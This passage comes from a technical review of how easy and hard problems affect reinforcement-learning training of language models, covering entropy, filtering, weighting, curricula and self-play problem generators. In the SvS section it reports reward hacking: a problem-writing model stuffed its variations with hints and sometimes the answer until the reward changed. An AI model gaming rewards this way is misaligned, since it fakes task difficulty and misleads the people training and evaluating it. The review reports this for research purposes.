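Training on easy problems probably reduces entropy. According to an approximation used by Xu and colleagues, reinforcing a token with probability $\pi$ lowers the entropy $H$ at its position if $\log\pi+H$ is positive and raises it if the sum is negative. In a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7%, reinforcing the likelier one lowers the entropy, and reinforcing the other raises it. Correct solutions to easy problems should consist mostly of tokens the model already favors, whereas a rare success on a hard problem is more likely to contain unusual ones.

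In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) identified tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse. They also found that less varied training data made the collapse worse. When they chose problems from clusters of similar ones instead of at random, entropy ended up lower at every training-set size but one. A generated set with many near-identical easy problems might have the same effect.

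But entropy can collapse even when few of the problems are easy. Xu and colleagues saw the sharp early drop when training on DAPO-Math-17K, which has few problems that are easy for the model they used. The timing fits the idea that the easiest available problems cause the damage early on, but they did not break the drop down by difficulty.

Low entropy doesn't reliably mean poor performance, either. Jin and colleagues compared entropy with average accuracy over 64 attempts as training progressed. On five mathematics benchmarks, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.42, so entropy was a poor predictor of accuracy. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the correlation was −0.89, so accuracy tended to rise as entropy fell.

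Pass@64 is a better test of the explanation, since lost variety should mainly affect success over many attempts. It correlated positively with entropy on all five mathematics benchmarks, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.59, which modestly supports the explanation. On LiveCodeBench, however, the correlation was −0.19.

Changing entropy deliberately gives stronger evidence than correlations do. When Jin and colleagues added a term that kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. An ordinary run improved quickly but then leveled off and ended with lower accuracy. The model therefore didn't need to lose entropy to improve, and losing it seems to have limited final accuracy on this test.

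*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of lower entropy depends on the model and the data. A strong model already favors correct solutions on an easy dataset, so concentrating more probability on them can help. On harder data, a model may instead become confident in a wrong solution. In a run that mixes the two, lower entropy can improve performance on the easy problems while preventing the model from finding solutions to the hard ones.

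The *POPE* experiments are the main evidence against entropy loss as the general explanation. When Qu and colleagues mixed easy and hard problems, entropy stayed stable or fell only slightly, yet progress on the hard problems still leveled off early. They also tried to raise entropy while training on hard problems alone, using either a bonus for varied output or a looser limit on updates. Entropy rose out of control, but random variation rarely leads to a long correct solution, and the model solved no more of the problems than before.

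Falling entropy could still matter in Sancaktar and colleagues' runs. To test this, a developer could train on an easy-heavy set and a balanced one, each with and without a term that holds entropy steady. If the easy-heavy set did worse than the balanced one only without that term, falling entropy would be the likely cause.

### Training that stays close to the starting model

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues propose the third explanation in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. A neural network turns its input into internal features, then uses them to produce an answer. In what researchers call lazy training, the network changes how it uses its features, but the features themselves barely change. It therefore improves quickly on problems that fit those features and slowly on others.

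A lazily trained model should behave almost like a linear approximation built from the starting model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on publicly released models by measuring how much each trained model's output probabilities differed from those of its approximation, using a measure that is zero when the two are identical. Four models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 0.04 and 0.13. Two models trained by imitation scored 12.7 and 17.9. The features of the reinforcement learning models had also changed much less than those of the imitation models.

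The contrast with imitation may be exaggerated, since the released models also differ in their training data and amount of training. The low scores are still good evidence that reinforcement learning stayed close to the starting models.

In the experiment with handwritten digits, the more the first training stage favored common digits, the worse the network's features fitted the rare ones and the longer the network took to learn them later. It did eventually reach perfect training accuracy on the rare digits.

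This explains why easy problems improve first without assuming that they hold back the hard ones. If the starting features don't suit a hard problem, the model learns it slowly even when the training set contains only hard problems, as happened in the hard-only runs on MATH. The explanation is therefore as much an alternative to premise 4 as support for it, because easy and hard problems can improve at very different rates in a mixed set even if neither affects the other.

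On problems that the starting model had never solved, pass@128 rose steadily during hard-only training but not during training on the full mixed set. The easier problems, or the attempts they took up, therefore held back progress on the harder ones in a way that the poor fit of the features does not fully explain.

### Interference from hard problems to easy ones

Practice on harder problems can also damage what a model has already learned. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on one problem at a time. Their 8-billion-parameter model trained on the first problem until it solved it in all 16 attempts. Its score on that problem fell to 8 out of 16 while it trained on a second problem, then recovered to 11 while it trained on a third.

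Cui and colleagues then went back to Q1. After 200 more steps, the model again solved it in all 16 attempts, but its score on four related problems fell from 64 out of 64 to 23. Average accuracy on two full benchmarks fell from 80.2% to 78.5%.

Most of the drop in the score on the mastered problems came before Q1 improved. Within 25 steps that score had fallen to 22 out of 64, while Q1 stood at 10 out of 16, slightly below where it had started. Learning Q1 therefore did not cause the initial drop. The early updates may have disrupted something more general.

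The results varied by model. The 2-billion-parameter version stayed at 16 out of 16 on its first problem through both later stages. While training on its second problem, the 4-billion-parameter version fell from 10 out of 16 to zero on that problem and rose from 5 to 12 on another it wasn't training on.

Measurements inside models are consistent with this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained models on single problems. Easy problems strengthened features linked to short calculations and weakened features linked to wordy connecting phrases, while hard problems did the opposite. Medium problems also weakened the connecting-phrase features. Some of these changes may come from rewarding lucky guesses on the hard problems.

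Single-problem training probably exaggerates the risk to easy problems in a mixed set. Cui and colleagues left the mastered problems out of training, so nothing corrected the damage. In a mixed set, those problems would have started to give a training signal again as the model began to fail them, and their pass rates would have recovered. A hard problem whose pass rate falls from 0.05 to 0.01 instead gives less signal than before. Easy and hard problems can interfere with each other, but a mixed set corrects the damage much better for easy problems than for hard ones.

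### Delay or lasting loss

If easy problems only delay learning on harder ones, a developer can compensate by training for longer. A flat learning curve doesn't rule out a delay, because ray interference predicts plateaus that eventually end. The lower plateau in *POPE* could be one of them.

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, pass@256 fell below its starting level. This is harder to explain as a delay, because a model that was only slow to learn hard problems would keep its starting score. The fall does not prove that the loss is permanent, since a model can lose an ability and regain it, as Q1's partial recovery in *ReSI-Math* shows.

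The two-stage test of premise 4 would distinguish a delay from lasting harm if the easy-trained model and the fresh copy made the same number of attempts at the hard problems. The easy-trained model would catch up with the fresh copy if the easy problems had only delayed it, and level off lower if they had done lasting harm. If it leveled off lower, measuring its entropy at the start of the second stage would help explain why.

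Some existing results come close to this test. Mordig and colleagues' schedules that moved from short chains to long ones did no worse than the others, which counts against lasting harm when the easy and hard problems share the same steps. The digit experiment also found a delay, although its first stage was supervised. In contrast, Aphale and Liu found that pass@10 dropped after extra imitation, which suggests that early training can limit later learning. However, their first stage used worked solutions rather than easy problems, and the larger model was unaffected.

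With a fixed budget, a long enough delay in learning hard problems has the same result as a lasting loss. Training only on hard problems also uses up the budget, and in *POPE* it raised pass@1 by 13 points on the hard training problems but by only 1.5 on AIME. The runs with hints did well on both while keeping the easy problems, which suggests that getting the first few successes on hard problems matters more than removing the easy ones.

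## Selecting, ordering and weighting problems by difficulty

A developer with a mostly easy problem set can leave some problems out, choose the training order, or change how strongly each problem affects the model's updates. Published methods often combine these controls, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

### Fixed pass-rate windows

The simplest way to select problems is to measure each one's pass rate once, before training, and keep those within a chosen range. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, tried this with two Qwen2.5 models on three sets of 10,000 competition problems: one mostly easy, one mostly hard and one evenly spread. They made 40 attempts per problem and removed problems that the model solved in at most 10% or at least 90% of attempts. Filtering changed final accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.2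 percentage points. Accuracy fell slightly in four of the six cases, including both with the mostly easy set.

A fixed window goes out of date as the model improves. Suppose one problem starts with a pass rate of 0.05 and another with 0.75. After the model gains three units on the Rasch scale, their pass rates are 0.51 and 0.98. A window of 0.1 to 0.9, applied at the start, would have discarded the first problem and kept the second.

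Bae and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on problems within a fixed pass-rate window of 0.2 to 0.8. When they selected problems using the model's own starting pass rates, it averaged 26.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, the same as with no filter. The average was 28.4% when they used a stronger model's pass rates instead. This might be because problems that a stronger model sometimes fails are harder for the trained model at first but stay useful for longer.

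### Filtering during training

Bae and colleagues' main method applies the window to the rollouts that training produces anyway. The model writes 16 rollouts for a problem. If the share of correct ones falls inside the window, the group joins the batch, and otherwise the program discards it. This continues until the batch has 16 groups. Problems that have come up least often go first. The table gives the average score on the five benchmarks, in percent:

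| Groups kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All groups | 26.3 |
| All except those with no correct rollout | 24.9 |
| All except those with only correct rollouts | 24.2 |
| Mixed groups only | 28.1 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 correct | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 correct | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 correct | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 correct | 29.9 |

(The paper prints 27.3 for mixed groups only, but the five scores it lists average 28.1.)

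The second and third rows are odd because replacing groups whose answers all received the same mark should do no harm, yet both scores fell below the unfiltered one. Bae and colleagues conclude that a filter should be balanced, removing both easy and hard problems, but chance is at least as good an explanation. One of the five benchmarks, AIME, appears to have only 30 questions, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.7 points. Differences of a point or two in this table therefore mean little. The gain of more than three points is more convincing because it appears in all three of the narrowest windows.

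The gain was smaller for a model with seven billion parameters, which averaged 39.6% without a filter and 41.8% with the window of 0.3 to 0.7. The paper highlights the filtered model's 12% gain on AMC problems over the model before reinforcement learning. The gain over unfiltered GRPO on that test was 4.8 points.

With filtering, the smaller model matched the best result of unfiltered training in fewer than half as many updates. But each update took longer, and Bae and colleagues found that the narrowest window could lengthen training overall, because a narrow window excludes many suitable problems by chance. By the binomial formula, even if every problem had a true pass rate of exactly 0.5, only 55% of groups of 16 attempts would have a measured pass rate between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 92% between 0.3 and 0.7.

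The filter also produced an unplanned progression from easier to harder problems. About half of the current model's attempts in its batches always succeeded. But when Bae and colleagues tested the model from before training and the finished model on the same batches, the later batches were harder for both.

### Discarding groups and discarding problems

Dynamic sampling is the loosest version of this filter because it discards only zero-variance groups. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *DAPO* after noticing that the share of problems with only correct rollouts kept growing during training, which left fewer useful groups in each batch.

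Yu and colleagues added the DAPO techniques to GRPO one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B. Dynamic sampling, added last, produced the largest gain, raising the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, though its effect might have been different if it had been added earlier. They report that total training time barely changed because faster progress per update offset the time spent on extra rollouts. That result depends on the hardware setup and on how many groups are discarded. Qu, Wang and colleagues found that dynamic sampling nearly doubled training time.

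*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling pushes training towards problems of medium difficulty, because the model will usually fail every attempt at a hard problem in a group of fixed size, and the problem is then dropped from the batch. The cause is the fixed group size rather than the discarding, since a group with no correct rollout would have contributed nothing anyway and the problem stays in the set for another try. *Reinforce-Ada* addresses this cause by giving harder problems more rollouts. A problem that the model solves one time in fifty produces at least one success in 15% of groups of eight and in 73% of groups of 64.

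Permanently removing problems the model has never solved also removes the hardest ones. A developer can instead set unsolved problems aside and test them again later, which can save computing time without losing them.

Permanently removing nearly solved problems leaves no data to correct the model if it forgets how to solve them, whereas an online filter brings a problem back once its pass rate drops. For the later stages of training in *GRPO-LEAD*, Zhang and Zuo (2025) kept only problems that the model had solved at most 75% of the time in the first stage. This cut the set from about 9,000 problems to 2,283, to which they added hard problems from another collection.

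### A larger share of hard coding problems

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, took selection furthest. At Tencent, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competitive programming in two stages. The first used about 9,000 problems of mixed difficulty with eight rollouts each. The second used only the hardest of the 175 problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, cutting the set from 72 to 50 and finally to 25, always keeping those with the lowest pass rates. The table gives pass@1 in percent on problems that the model had not trained on:

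| Training | LiveCodeBench 08–11 (166 problems) | LeetCode contests (32) | Codeforces contests (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| 9,000 mixed problems | 67.6 | 59.2 | 10.2 |
| All 175 problems | 50.6 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Hardest problems only | 63.6 | 55.0 | 14.2 |
| Mixed problems, then hardest | 69.9 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
| The same, with 109 more hard problems | 71.2 | 67.8 | 18.8 |

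Codeforces problems are the hardest of the three, and scores on them improved only when training included a stage on hard problems. A larger Tencent model showed the same pattern. Its Codeforces score fell from 15.5% to 12.3% in the mixed stage and rose to 19.4% after the hard stage. The test has 33 problems, so each change amounts to one or two problems.

Adding the 109 hard problems raised every score, but only by about two problems on LiveCodeBench and less than one on each of the other tests. It also made the training set larger and more varied, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the gains.

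Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse in the third row to easy problems, which they say dilute the signal and can destabilize training. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the hard stage used 64 rollouts per problem (the paper gives 80 in one place) and a limit of 32,000 tokens, while the run on all 175 problems had a limit of 24,000. Training on the 9,000 mixed problems, which also included easy ones, raised the LiveCodeBench score by more than seven points.

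A smaller experiment shows the limits of selecting problems by pass rate. Zhu and colleagues trained the model on four problems that it initially solved between 12% and 22% of the time, so a pass-rate window would have treated them alike. Within 60 steps, the pass rate had reached about 80% on two of them and 37% on another, while the fourth was still at 12.5%.

### Adjusting the target difficulty

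Kimi k1.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI described in January 2025, is an early example of ordering problems by difficulty when training a large model. According to Sancaktar and colleagues, the developers moved from easy problems to harder ones in stages chosen by hand. They also used prioritized sampling, which draws problems with lower success rates more often. If the chance of drawing a problem is proportional to its failure rate, $1-p$, its expected training signal without division becomes proportional to $p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at a pass rate of 0.33 instead of 0.5.

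Hand-chosen stages can run ahead of the model or lag behind it. Shi and colleagues' method, AdaRFT, lets recent rewards set the pace. Each problem has a difficulty score $d$ from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of failures in 128 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The program keeps a target difficulty $T$, starting at 0, and trains on the 1,024 problems whose scores are closest to it. After each step it updates the target from the batch's average reward $R$:

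$$T' = \operatorname{clip}\left(T+\eta\tanh\left(\alpha(R-\beta)\right),\ d_{\min},\ d_{\max}\right).$$

The clip keeps the target between the lowest and highest difficulty scores. Shi and colleagues set $\eta=50$, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.5$. If the target is 20 and the model solves 70% of the batch, $\tanh(2\times0.2)$ is 0.38, so the target rises by 19 to 39, and the next batch comes from problems with scores near that target. If the model solves 40% of that batch, the target falls by about 10, to 29. Solving every problem in a batch raises the target by 38, so the method can cross most of the difficulty range in a few steps.

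The target difficulty stops changing when the model solves a share $\beta$ of its problems, so a higher $\beta$ means training on easier problems. A $\beta$ of 0.5 worked better than 0.2 or 0.8.

Shi and colleagues compared AdaRFT with ordinary training, the fixed window described earlier, and a schedule that raised difficulty by the same amount at every step. They used PPO, an older algorithm that predicts scores with a second network, and about 100 training steps. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

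| Model | Training set | No control | Fixed window | Fixed schedule | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Mostly easy | 38.5 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| 1.5B | Evenly spread | 37.2 | 37.9 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| 1.5B | Mostly hard | 37.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| 7B | Mostly easy | 45.1 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 45.9 |
| 7B | Evenly spread | 44.7 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| 7B | Mostly hard | 44.2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 46.8 |

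AdaRFT did best in all six cases, but its gains were smallest on the mostly easy sets, at less than one point. A likely reason is that these sets had few hard problems for it to move on to.

The "no control" column also directly tests the warning about easy problems, since it compares different mixes while holding the model and number of steps fixed. Both models did best on the mostly easy set, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the warning. However, the differences are small, and an average over benchmarks from grade-school to olympiad level could hide a loss on the hardest.

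The difficulty labels may account for part of this. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the general-purpose 7B model only on problems that the specialized mathematics model solved at least 85% of the time. The 7B model's average reward early in training was between 0.4 and 0.6, so the problems were not easy for it.

Shi and colleagues report that AdaRFT cuts training time by up to half, but they do not count the 1.28 million rollouts needed to label 10,000 problems with 128 attempts each. They point out that many developers measure pass rates anyway, and that 64 attempts usually give nearly the same difficulty scores. AdaRFT also outperformed ordinary training when it used difficulty ratings from GPT-4o, which need no rollouts, though by less than when it used pass rates.

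### Easy first, hard first or medium first

Mordig and colleagues found that no ordering of the problems helped on chains of arithmetic. Sancaktar and colleagues got a less clear-cut result with generated programming problems. They trained Qwen3-8B Base on their set of 24,967 problems for 40,000 steps, using several schedules and three random seeds per schedule.

The easy-first schedule spent 10,000 steps on the easiest bin, 10,000 on medium problems and 10,000 on hard ones. Between these stages were two transitions of 5,000 steps each, with 75% of the problems coming from the earlier bin and 25% from the later one. The hard-first schedule reversed the stages. The medium-first schedule used only medium problems for 17,500 steps, changed over during the next 2,500, and used only easy-medium problems for the last 20,000. Over the whole run, the sampling weights add up as follows:

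| Schedule | Easy | Easy-medium | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy first | 34% | 0% | 38% | 28% |
| Hard first | 28% | 0% | 38% | 34% |
| Medium first | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% |

With uniform sampling, most of the progress came from the easy problems, and Sancaktar and colleagues judged the result suboptimal. Models trained with the easy-first schedule learned fastest and did well on easy LiveCodeBench problems but tended to fall behind on harder ones. The medium-first schedule gave more balanced results, with higher scores on medium problems but limited gains on hard ones. Models learned a little more slowly with the hard-first schedule than with the medium-first one, and their results varied much more between seeds, probably because early progress depended on a few lucky successes.

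Sancaktar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that starting with harder problems preserves the model's ability to explore. But the medium-first schedule also left out the 10,000 easiest problems, so its advantage may come from selection rather than order. They acknowledge that its advantage over training only on medium problems needs more investigation. The easy-first and hard-first schedules are a better test of order because they use similar mixes of problems.

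The medium-first run also provides weak evidence that easier problems can do harm. After about 20,000 steps, when training switched to easy-medium problems, performance on medium and hard test problems stopped improving and in some cases fell slightly. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that easier problems were again pulling the model towards simple tasks. But the switch also removed medium problems from the training set, and progress might have slowed by then anyway. Training a copy on medium problems for all 40,000 steps would help show whether the switch mattered. If the copy kept improving, the switch would be the cause, and if it leveled off too, the model had probably learned most of what it could from the medium problems.

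### Weighting the updates

Weighting keeps every problem in the set but changes how much each one's rollouts affect the model's updates. The simplest method is to remove GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weakens the signal from hard problems as well as easy ones.

Zhang and Zuo's GRPO-LEAD keeps the division and multiplies the result by a weight that depends on the share of correct rollouts, $\hat p$:

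$$w(\hat p)=0.4+\frac{1.1}{1+e^{10(\hat p-0.75)}}.$$

Correct rollouts get the weight $w(\hat p)$, which is about 1.5 when few rollouts are correct, 0.95 when three quarters are, and 0.48 when all are. Wrong rollouts get $w(1-\hat p)$.

The second half of that rule matters a great deal for easy problems. Ignoring a separate reward for short solutions, the method gives these advantages in groups of eight:

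| Correct rollouts | Each correct rollout, before weighting | Each correct rollout, after | Each wrong rollout, before weighting | Each wrong rollout, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | +3.96 | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | +1.42 | −1.00 | −1.42 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | +0.24 | −2.65 | −3.96 |

The first and last rows are symmetric. The weighting amplifies a rare failure on an easy problem as much as a rare success on a hard one, although Zhang and Zuo describe it as a way to strengthen learning on hard problems. It reduces the reward for success on problems the model usually solves. If the rare failure is a correct solution that the verifier wrongly rejected, the weighting amplifies the effect of that error. Zhang and Zuo report shorter and more accurate solutions from the full method, which also includes the reward for short solutions and a penalty for wrong answers.

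*F-GRPO* uses a simpler weight, which does reduce the influence of easy problems. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, multiply every advantage in a group by

$$(1-\hat p)^\gamma,$$

usually with $\gamma=0.5$. The weight is 0.94 when one of eight rollouts is correct, 0.71 when four are, and 0.35 when seven are.

Their reasoning explains one way practice on easy problems could narrow the range of methods a model uses. Suppose the model solves a problem 90% of the time, and 5% of its attempts use a correct but unusual method. If a group of attempts produces an update but doesn't include the unusual method, training tends to shift probability towards the common methods. By their formula, this happens in 17% of groups of two, 39% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 32. The figure is highest for groups of eight, a common choice, because groups of two often produce no update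 and groups of 32 usually include the unusual method.

The table compares Qwen2.5-7B's scores, in percent, under several treatments. Training used mathematics problems. The last column averages three tests of abilities other than mathematics. Each group had eight rollouts unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other tests, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
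| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| GRPO, penalty for leaving the starting model | 37.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| DS-GRPO, a rival method | 37.7 | 73.8 | 68.3 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

F-GRPO recovered almost all of the mathematics pass@256 that ordinary GRPO had lost, without using more rollouts, but it did not raise pass@256 above the model's starting level.

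The row with the lower learning rate is a control, because F-GRPO also makes the average update smaller. Shrinking all updates recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points on mathematics but only 2.0 of the 7.4 points on the other tests, so the way F-GRPO distributes the weight seems to matter more on those tests.

Plyusov and colleagues tested the weight on three models with three training algorithms. It raised mathematics pass@256 in all nine combinations, by 3.9 points on average, without lowering pass@1 in any of them. They did not compare training sets made up mostly of easy problems with balanced ones, so the results show that the weight limits narrowing in general, but not how well it would correct a skewed set.

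*Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) combines weighting with dynamic sampling. It amplifies only rare correct answers on hard problems, without the heavier penalties that GRPO-LEAD puts on failures on easy ones.

### What one developer reports

Few companies publish how they control problem difficulty when training the models they sell, but Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it briefly. Composer 2 is a programming agent that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, Cursor sampled harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by simple measures such as the number of turns and thinking tokens in the rollouts.

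Cursor never trains on the same task twice, so it can't use methods such as MoPPS that estimate a problem's difficulty from its training history. The model also can't saturate a task by repeating it. This approach requires a very large supply of tasks.

Cursor also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so can magnify trivial differences in reward, especially on easy problems. Its reward includes small adjustments for length and style, so eight correct rollouts may not get identical scores. Suppose seven score 1.00 and one scores 0.99. Without division, the last rollout has an advantage of about −0.009. With division, it gets −2.65, the same as a complete failure among seven successes, so a task that the model always solves would still produce full-strength updates.

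Both average performance and the best result from several attempts rose throughout training, which is evidence that reinforcement learning at this scale need not narrow what a model can do. Cursor does not report a run without oversampling hard tasks, so the results are not evidence that oversampling caused the gains.

### The controls applied to one set

These methods act differently on the same problems. For Sancaktar and colleagues' easy-heavy set, the table estimates how each method would divide the training signal between the four bins, assuming groups of eight and that the model being trained has the same pass rates as the student. Only the methods in the first and last rows divide by the standard deviation. The last column gives the number of groups the model must generate for each group used in training.

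| Control | 0.85–0.97 | 0.61–0.85 | 0.26–0.61 | 0.10–0.26 | Groups generated per group used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 24% | 37% | 30% | 9% | 1.0 |
| Division removed | 21% | 38% | 33% | 8% | 1.0 |
| Dynamic sampling | 21% | 38% | 33% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Easiest bin left out | 0% | 48% | 42% | 11% | 1.0 |
| Online filter, 0.2 to 0.8 | 12% | 41% | 40% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Sampling in proportion to failure rate | 5% | 27% | 50% | 18% | 1.0 |
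| F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 17% | 33% | 37% | 13% | 1.0 |

Dynamic sampling fills the batch with useful groups but does not correct the skew. The online filter halves the easiest bin's share, but it discards half of all groups and slightly reduces the hardest bin's share as well. A balanced window is designed to favor medium problems, so it is a poor way to get more signal from hard ones.

Sampling by failure rate has the strongest effect on the hardest bin. In very large groups, F-GRPO with $\gamma=1$ and no division would split the signal in the same way, since both methods multiply it by $1-p$. Weighting generates rollouts for easy problems and then gives them little weight, while sampling generates those rollouts for harder problems instead. However, sampling needs a pass rate before the rollouts exist, whereas weighting can calculate it from the rollouts.

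A schedule that draws every problem equally often changes the order of the problems but not the overall mix. The order determines which problems the model trains on while its policy entropy is still high, so such a schedule could help if early practice on easy problems reduces the variety of the model's outputs. If problems in the same batch interfere with each other, separating them by difficulty could also help, though the model may then forget what it learned at earlier levels.

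None of these controls adds hard problems to the set. The hardest bin has only 2,220 problems, so a developer who drew half of every batch from it would repeat each of its problems about ten times as often as the others. If the trained model became three units stronger than the student, its pass rates on that bin would be between 0.69 and 0.88, and the developer would have only easy problems to choose from with any method in the table.

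## Generating problems at a chosen difficulty

A developer who runs short of hard problems can generate more, but teacher models often write long or broken problems when simply asked for hard ones. Steering them requires a measure of difficulty. Most methods use the pass rate, and they differ mainly in how they use it to shape the next problem.

### Reporting results to the teacher

Sancaktar and colleagues built a generator that prompts the teacher to write harder or easier versions of a problem, based on the student's pass rate and sample solutions. It runs for six rounds per seed, and in each round the teacher receives only the latest version and its results. They don't train the teacher, so they steer it only through the prompt.

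In the dice example, the pass rate fell from 0.875 to 0.25 when the teacher limited the number of dice. The original problem needs one running count for each total, while the revision needs one for each combination of total and number of dice, so the method became more complex, not just the wording. With eight attempts per version, a drop this large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if the versions were equally hard.

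This process gave about four times as many usable problems as writing the same number independently from each seed, because fewer were malformed or too hard. It had much less effect on the mix of difficulties, which stayed mostly easy. A developer who wants a particular mix still has to select versions by pass rate, but has several to choose from.

The sample solutions can also expose weak tests. In the scheduling problem whose five tests all had the answer "True", the solutions showed that the student was just adding up running times. Given a target pass rate of 0.35 to 0.65 and a request for more varied outputs, the teacher added a cost budget and wrote new tests, two with the answer "True" and three with "False". The student's pass rate then fell from 1 to 0.625.

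The new tests still don't test the hardest part of the problem, finding an order for the tasks. A program can pass all five without trying any orders. It only has to look for missing dependencies, compare each task's running time with its deadline, and compare the total time and fully discounted cost with the limits. The pass rate reached the target, but it doesn't measure the skill the teacher meant to test.

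### Rewarding the problem writer

In self-play, reinforcement learning trains the problem writer as well as the solver. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model for both jobs. The model writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. The model then has to work out the output, a suitable input or the program from the other parts. If a share $s$ of its attempts succeed, the reward for writing the problem is

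$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts at a problem, the writer gets a reward of 0.125 if seven succeed, 0.5 if four succeed and 0.875 if only one succeeds, but the reward drops from this maximum to 0 if none do. If the true pass rate is $p$ and the model makes $n$ attempts, the average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. This peaks at a pass rate of about 0.26 with eight attempts and about 0.11 with 32, so making more attempts to measure difficulty more precisely also pushes the writer towards harder problems.

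Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. They had no program to compute the answers, so they used the Solver's most common answer out of ten as the reference. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match it, the Challenger's reward is

$$r=\max\left(0,\;1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{|C|}{B}\right),$$

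where $|C|/B$ is the share of the batch made up of similarly worded questions, including this one. If six of the ten answers agree, the difficulty part of the reward is $1-2\times0.1=0.8$. If a quarter of the batch is worded similarly, the reward drops to 0.55. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where three to seven of its answers agree.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.1%. Absolute Zero raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's combined average for programming and mathematics from 39.8% to 46.8%.

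Only a small part of the second gain came from training the writer. When Zhao and colleagues left the writer untrained, the model still reached 45.4%. Removing the past problems that the writer's prompt includes as examples to differ from lowered the score more, to 43.8%. Training the writer may have added little partly because every valid problem enters the training pool whatever its reward, so the reward changes what the writer produces next without filtering what it has already produced. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that writing and solving interfere with each other when one model does both.

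Variety also mattered in R-Zero. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for similar questions, the mathematics average fell by 3.3 points, compared with 1.7 when they removed the difficulty filter. The filter mattered more on general reasoning tests, where removing it lowered scores by 4.5 points, compared with 2.4 for removing the penalty.

### Falling answer accuracy

R-Zero's reference answers became less reliable as training went on. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and compared the reference answers with GPT-4o's. They also tested models from different stages of training on the same questions, again treating GPT-4o's answers as correct:

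| Questions from | Reference answers matching GPT-4o | Starting model's score | Score of the Solver from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 79% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| Round 2 | 69% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Round 3 | 63% | 44.0% | 47.0% |

They attribute the falling scores in the last column to harder questions. But ambiguous questions would also lower the scores, and the starting model did slightly better on the second set than on the first. GPT-4o probably also makes more mistakes on harder questions, so the true accuracy of the reference answers could be above 63%. Wrong references are especially harmful here because each is the Solver's most common answer, so training reinforces the mistake it already makes most often.

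The gains also didn't last. The four-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1% to 46.5% in the fourth round. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked at 27.4% after the first round and had fallen to 25.2% after the fourth. Worsening reference answers are a plausible cause, but Huang and colleagues did not isolate their effect.

Later systems rely more on outside tools or checks. *Agent0* (2025) gives the solver tools and rewards the writer for the solver's uncertainty and for how often the solver uses the tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to questions that require looking up information with a search engine. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. Rewarding tool use could create a new kind of false difficulty, because a question can take many searches without requiring much reasoning.

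### Variations on hard problems

*Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses SvS, a self-play method that creates new problems during training by varying ones whose answers are already known. When the model solves a problem only occasionally, it uses one of its correct solutions to write variations that should have the same answer. It then attempts these variations, and training rewards both the writing and the solving.

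At first, a variation earned a reward if the model solved it at least once. The model learned to fill the variations with hints, sometimes including the answer. The researchers then rewarded only variations with a pass rate in a middle range, so giving away the answer no longer earned a reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on DAPO-Math-17K and tested it on six sets of competition problems. SvS uses more rollouts than ordinary RLVR, so they also ran several controls. The table gives average scores in percent:

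| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 22.5 | 44.6 |
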